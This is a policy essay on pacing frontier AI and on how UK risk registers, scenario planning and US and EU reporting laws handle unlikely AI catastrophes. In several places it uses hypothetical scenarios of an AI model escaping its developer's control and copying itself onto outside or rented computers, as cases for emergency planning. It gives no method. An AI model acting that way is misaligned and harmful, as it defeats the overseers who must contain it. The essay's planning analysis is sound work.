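OpenAI has proposed a more precise trigger. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure for such limits. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should compare their models by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

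A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If *p*₁ to *p*_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives every correct token a 25% chance, its perplexity is 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge collection of text.

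Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes limits under which each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI systems. This is an if-then commitment with a numerical trigger. As loss has fallen, models have improved at reasoning and mathematics, and a company can use loss to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining.

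Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which rewards a model for good results, such as a correct proof or working code. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic worries a limit would push companies to get more out of this stage, which brings alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the time to find better ways to train models. In OpenAI's data, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a scale of general capability and GPT-4o only 127. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference, which a limit on loss alone would have missed.

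Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two companies' models both give the next word a 1 in 16 chance. The perplexity is 16 if the word is a single token, but only 4 if it is split into two tokens, each with a 1 in 4 chance, although the predictions are equally good. Companies could solve this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but they would also have to make sure that no model had been trained on that text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the same difficulty and suggests starting with the trend within each company's own family of models.

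The trend can be misleading on its own. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the later model was far more capable. A regulator who watched only perplexity would have thought that progress had nearly stopped. The figures then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

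The hardest part would be choosing the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Without such predictions, a government can measure loss precisely and still not know which value is dangerous. An unusually large fall in perplexity could still be a reason to start a review and test the model thoroughly before anyone used it.

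Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three other things: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure is similar to the 50% sign that Sarma and colleagues suggest, and it bears directly on the self-improvement that Amodei wants to slow. But if AI writes 90% of a company's code while people still choose every experiment, the share could be 90% or close to zero, depending on what is counted. Governments should set the definition before any company gets near the limit, while no company yet knows which definition would suit it best.

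## How do governments plan for unlikely AI catastrophes today?

Most of the pacing ideas are still proposals. Governments plan for AI catastrophes mainly with tools they built for floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks, along with a few new laws that require AI companies to report on themselves. The UK is a good case to study in detail because it publishes much of its method, and Mengesha and colleagues consider its AI policy by far the most advanced of any government's.

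### How the UK ranks its risks

The UK government keeps a classified list, the National Security Risk Assessment, of the most serious dangers to the country. It published the latest public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. A government department is responsible for each risk and writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it, which is the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The department scores the scenario's impact and likelihood each from 1 to 5, and panels of experts challenge the scores.

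The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives these bands for likelihood:

| Score | Chance that the scenario happens |
|---|---|
| 5 | Above 25% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | Below 0.2% |

The estimated chance covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster. Mengesha and colleagues describe a two-year horizon for the whole assessment, but that horizon now applies only to the malicious risks.

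The UK government has changed how far ahead it assesses risks more than once. The *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* looked five years ahead in 2015, but a few years later officials were using two years for every risk. The official in charge argued that they could say more about a risk over a shorter period. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed. "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer," he told a House of Lords committee, whose 2021 report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* examined the whole risk-planning system.

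To be included in the assessment, a risk has also had to meet a minimum likelihood. Older official instructions, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), generally required at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the risk happening in the next year. (The instructions also give this minimum as 0.00001%, but the correct figure is 0.001%.) For an attack, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable. The current rule may be different.

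Few estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe would fall below this minimum. Even the sceptics in the 2023 study gave a 0.12% chance by 2100. Spread evenly over 77 years, that is about 1.6 in 100,000 a year, just above the minimum. The sceptics expected change to come slowly, so their figure for the next few years might fall below it, but almost everyone else's would be well above.

Two other rules in the instructions are bigger obstacles. Officials could leave out a risk if there wasn't enough evidence to assess it, as is the case for most AI catastrophes. They could also leave out a risk if its impact was similar to that of a more likely one, so an AI-assisted pandemic might be dropped because a natural pandemic is already on the list. That would make sense for planning hospital beds, since patients need the same care wherever the disease came from. But a plan for natural outbreaks gives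 nobody a reason to screen DNA orders or test AI models.

### Why AI is missing from the emergency list

The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The government has a separate *Chronic risks analysis*, with 26 entries and a different method, for chronic risks, which do their damage gradually over many years. The government puts AI in the chronic group, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

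In February 2026, the government received a parliamentary question on whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the existing register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that all its risks were under review. Eight days later, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress". The guide to the July register still classes AI as a chronic risk.

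That label suits some of the dangers, such as job losses or a gradual loss of human influence, but an AI model that copied itself onto outside computers over a weekend would be an acute risk by the government's definition.

AI can still affect the emergency list indirectly, because departments have to show how chronic risks could make acute ones worse. Suppose a cyberattack on the power grid has a 0.8% chance over two years, and AI tools triple that chance to 2.4%. The likelihood score would rise from 2 to 3, and officials might give the attack more attention. This method works for existing dangers that AI makes worse, but works badly for an escaped AI system, because the list has no older emergency whose score could go up.

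### The pandemic that didn't fit the plan

The UK's influenza plans failed against COVID-19. The register that ranked influenza first also covered other new infectious diseases, but its 2017 edition estimated that such a disease might kill up to 100 people, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. In January 2023, Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the Lords committee, told the House of Lords (2023) that some 211,000 people had died of COVID-19.

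The estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about 2,000. At the time, each point on the five-point impact scale stood for a tenfold increase, so the error was worth more than three points. The main mistake was about how bad the outbreak could be, so a better forecast of whether a coronavirus would arrive wouldn't have corrected it. AI planners could easily make the same mistake by listing a danger but describing only a mild version of it.

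The government also had problems that a more accurate ranking of risks would not have solved. It failed to act on things it already knew. A 2016 exercise called Cygnus rehearsed an influenza pandemic and led to a recommendation for a document setting out which organisation would do what. The Lords committee found that this apparently hadn't been done properly by 2020, and decision-making in the first weeks was confused. The officials running the government's 2018 strategy for biological threats were supposed to report to a subcommittee of ministers, but the government disbanded the subcommittee in July 2019, five months before doctors in Wuhan identified the virus. The Cabinet Office unit that coordinated emergency planning also had no power to audit other departments' plans.

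The Lords committee concluded that a single two-year horizon was wrong for many risks. It wanted the government to rely less on predicting particular disasters and more on general resilience, and to write down who would do what in every major type of emergency. One of its witnesses suggested replacing the likelihood score with a score for how well the country could respond. A member complained in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) that the system had "a bias against low-likelihood, high-impact risks". A later review by the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a wider range of scenarios and more attention to how risks affect one another.

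The government has adopted some of this. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread, and the country has held its largest ever pandemic exercise. The Cabinet Office is also setting up panels of outside experts to examine the plans for the worst emergencies. It is reviewing how it assesses risks, including whether to use several scenarios for each one, and will make changes from 2027. The most thorough improvements, though, are for pandemics, which the country has recently experienced.

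Like the UK, which prepared for the wrong disease, the United States relied for years on a narrow set of scenarios and prepared for too few kinds of disaster. A few years after the September 11 attacks, American planners chose 15 national scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues note that this set continued to shape the official list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

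### Five AI futures and 23 capabilities

The UK government has done much more imaginative work on AI outside the register. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures and asks officials to test their policies against them:

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Little disruption, and security measures contain most harms |
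| Open Frontier | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Considerable job losses, and many harms are hard to contain |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | An economic boom in which people still oversee most work |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Widespread job losses, with most of the profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all mental tasks | AI systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks while developers race |

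For the first version, in 2023, the team used morphological analysis, as CFG did for its own AI stories. The team cut 32 combinations of five uncertainties to 13, and experts voted for the five of those they considered most varied and informative. The 2026 version adds a sixth uncertainty, about job losses. None of the scenarios has a probability, and all assume that the UK government does nothing, so that officials can see what a policy would change.

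The Government Office for Science concludes that without government intervention, AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms". It published this conclusion a month before the register, which still treats AI as a gradual problem. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because the first describes what could happen and the second ranks emergencies that officials feel able to assess. But no one has to prepare for a danger just because it appears in the first document.

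The scenarios are also too broad to use as emergency plans. An official responsible for the power grid who reads Take-Off would still have to invent the actual crisis, including what the AI system does on the first day and who finds out. The Government Office for Science encourages departments to write these details themselves. Mengesha and colleagues had already written more specific crises for their capability-planning pilot, and judged that each could occur in at least two of the five futures. If they are right, an official who finds Take-Off far-fetched still can't dismiss those crises, although most of them fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

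The government uses its National Capabilities Assessment to check what it could do in an emergency. In 2026, the assessment covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team tried to find faults in the results. The Cabinet Office says it is dealing with the "systemic findings" but hasn't published them.

This is the most promising of the UK's tools for AI, because officials use it to check whether the country could cope with a disaster, not how likely one is. Mengesha and colleagues call it the only current UK route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis. But likelihood still affects it indirectly, because officials test the capabilities against planning assumptions drawn from the scenarios in the main risk assessment, such as how many people might lose power and for how long. An AI-assisted blackout is therefore partly covered, since people need heat and water whatever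 the cause of the blackout. But no flood or storm would require officials to find every copy of an escaped AI model or order a cloud company to shut down its computers. If no AI emergency is in the risk assessment, there is little reason for the test to include these tasks. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that no public body is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

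### Where the new AI laws draw the line

American state laws define an AI catastrophe mainly by how much harm it does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no minimum probability below which a company can ignore it.

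California's $1 billion threshold is far lower than the ones forecasters use. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about losses above $100 billion. A low threshold is useful because smaller incidents are more likely and can serve as warnings.

California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

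The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for reporting incidents based on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, and ten days for a death.

The differences matter most for fast-moving incidents. If a model escaped and could spread to new computers every day, a report after 15 days would be useful mainly for the investigation. A report after two or three days might still help someone stop it, but only if the agency that received it could act. Mengesha and colleagues argue that reporting laws rest on the assumption that it could. The laws specify when companies must report but don't ensure that the government can trace the system responsible, contain it and repair the damage.

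Incident reports cannot reveal a danger that has never materialised. To learn about such dangers, governments depend on the companies' published frameworks, in which the companies themselves judge which risks are serious. The audits in Illinois are a useful addition because an independent auditor can check that judgement.

### Why preparation loses votes

A government that prevents a disaster usually can't prove it. Suppose a catastrophe has a 4% chance of happening during one term of office, and a good programme halves it. If 100 governments each ran the programme, about 96 would have had no disaster anyway. Two more would avoid a disaster because of the programme, but nobody would know which two, so a minister who paid for it could expect little credit in any of these 98 cases. In the other two, the disaster would happen despite the programme, and voters would probably blame the government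 for failing to stop it.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US county results in presidential elections with federal spending on disasters. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent on preparing, even though each dollar of preparation saved an estimated $15 or so in later damage. The study covered familiar hazards like storms and floods, which voters can easily picture. Voters may be even less likely to reward preparation for a disaster that has never happened.

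AI companies have a similar reason to do too little. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* observes that everyone benefits from a society that can absorb shocks, while the costs fall on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity. Each company would therefore prefer the others to take these steps.

Attention also fades between disasters. Jim Hall, a professor of climate risk, told the Lords committee that resilience is easy to forget "when you are not in the middle of an emergency". The Hazards Forum has since warned another Lords committee that routine cost-cutting can slowly remove the spare capacity that protects people from rare disasters. Each cut looks sensible at the time because the spare beds or staff aren't being used.

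A frightening event can reverse all this for a while, as the terrorism scenarios and the new pandemic exercises show. An AI incident that killed a few dozen people might improve preparedness more than any forecast. But governments would then probably prepare for another incident of the same kind. If criminals had used AI to attack hospitals, for instance, governments would spend money on securing hospital computers, but they might give no more attention than before to the risk of losing control of an AI system.

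### Who would notice a 1% risk?

If forecasters agreed that an AI catastrophe had a 1% chance, its weight in the UK's risk register would depend on the period the forecast covered. A 1% chance over the next five years would score 2 or 3 out of 5 for likelihood, and with the highest impact score, the catastrophe would be among the country's serious risks. If the forecast ran to 2100, the chance over five years would be only about 0.07%, which would score 1. A risk at the old minimum of 1 in 100,000 a year would get the same score, though it is about fourteen times less likely.

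The impact scale has the opposite problem, because it stops at 5. The government now gives that score to a major failure of the drinking water supply, and human extinction would also get a 5. The chart would show the two events as equally severe, and if the water failure were more likely, it would appear more urgent. The register can therefore include a 1% catastrophe, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend on one.

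The forecasters' 1% risk would probably not reach that stage today, because the government doesn't list an AI catastrophe as a separate emergency. The AI scenarios would alert officials to the danger whether its probability was 1% or 0.01%, but they don't oblige anyone to act. The capabilities assessment would reveal some of the gaps, mainly those that also apply to older kinds of disaster. California's law would cover a 1% risk if the company judged it to be foreseeable and material, but a company that is behind its rivals has a reason to judge that it isn't.

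The UK could fix much of this cheaply when it changes its risk assessment in 2027. If officials added one sudden AI emergency, such as a model that escapes and spreads to rented computers, a department would have to take charge of it and write a worst-case scenario. The planning assumptions could then include the tasks that only an AI crisis requires, and the next capabilities assessment could test them. Chances of 0.1% and 5% are both far above the old minimum, so ministers could include the risk without agreeing on which is right. They would still have to accept a score based on very little evidence. The older instructions let officials avoid this by leaving the risk out.
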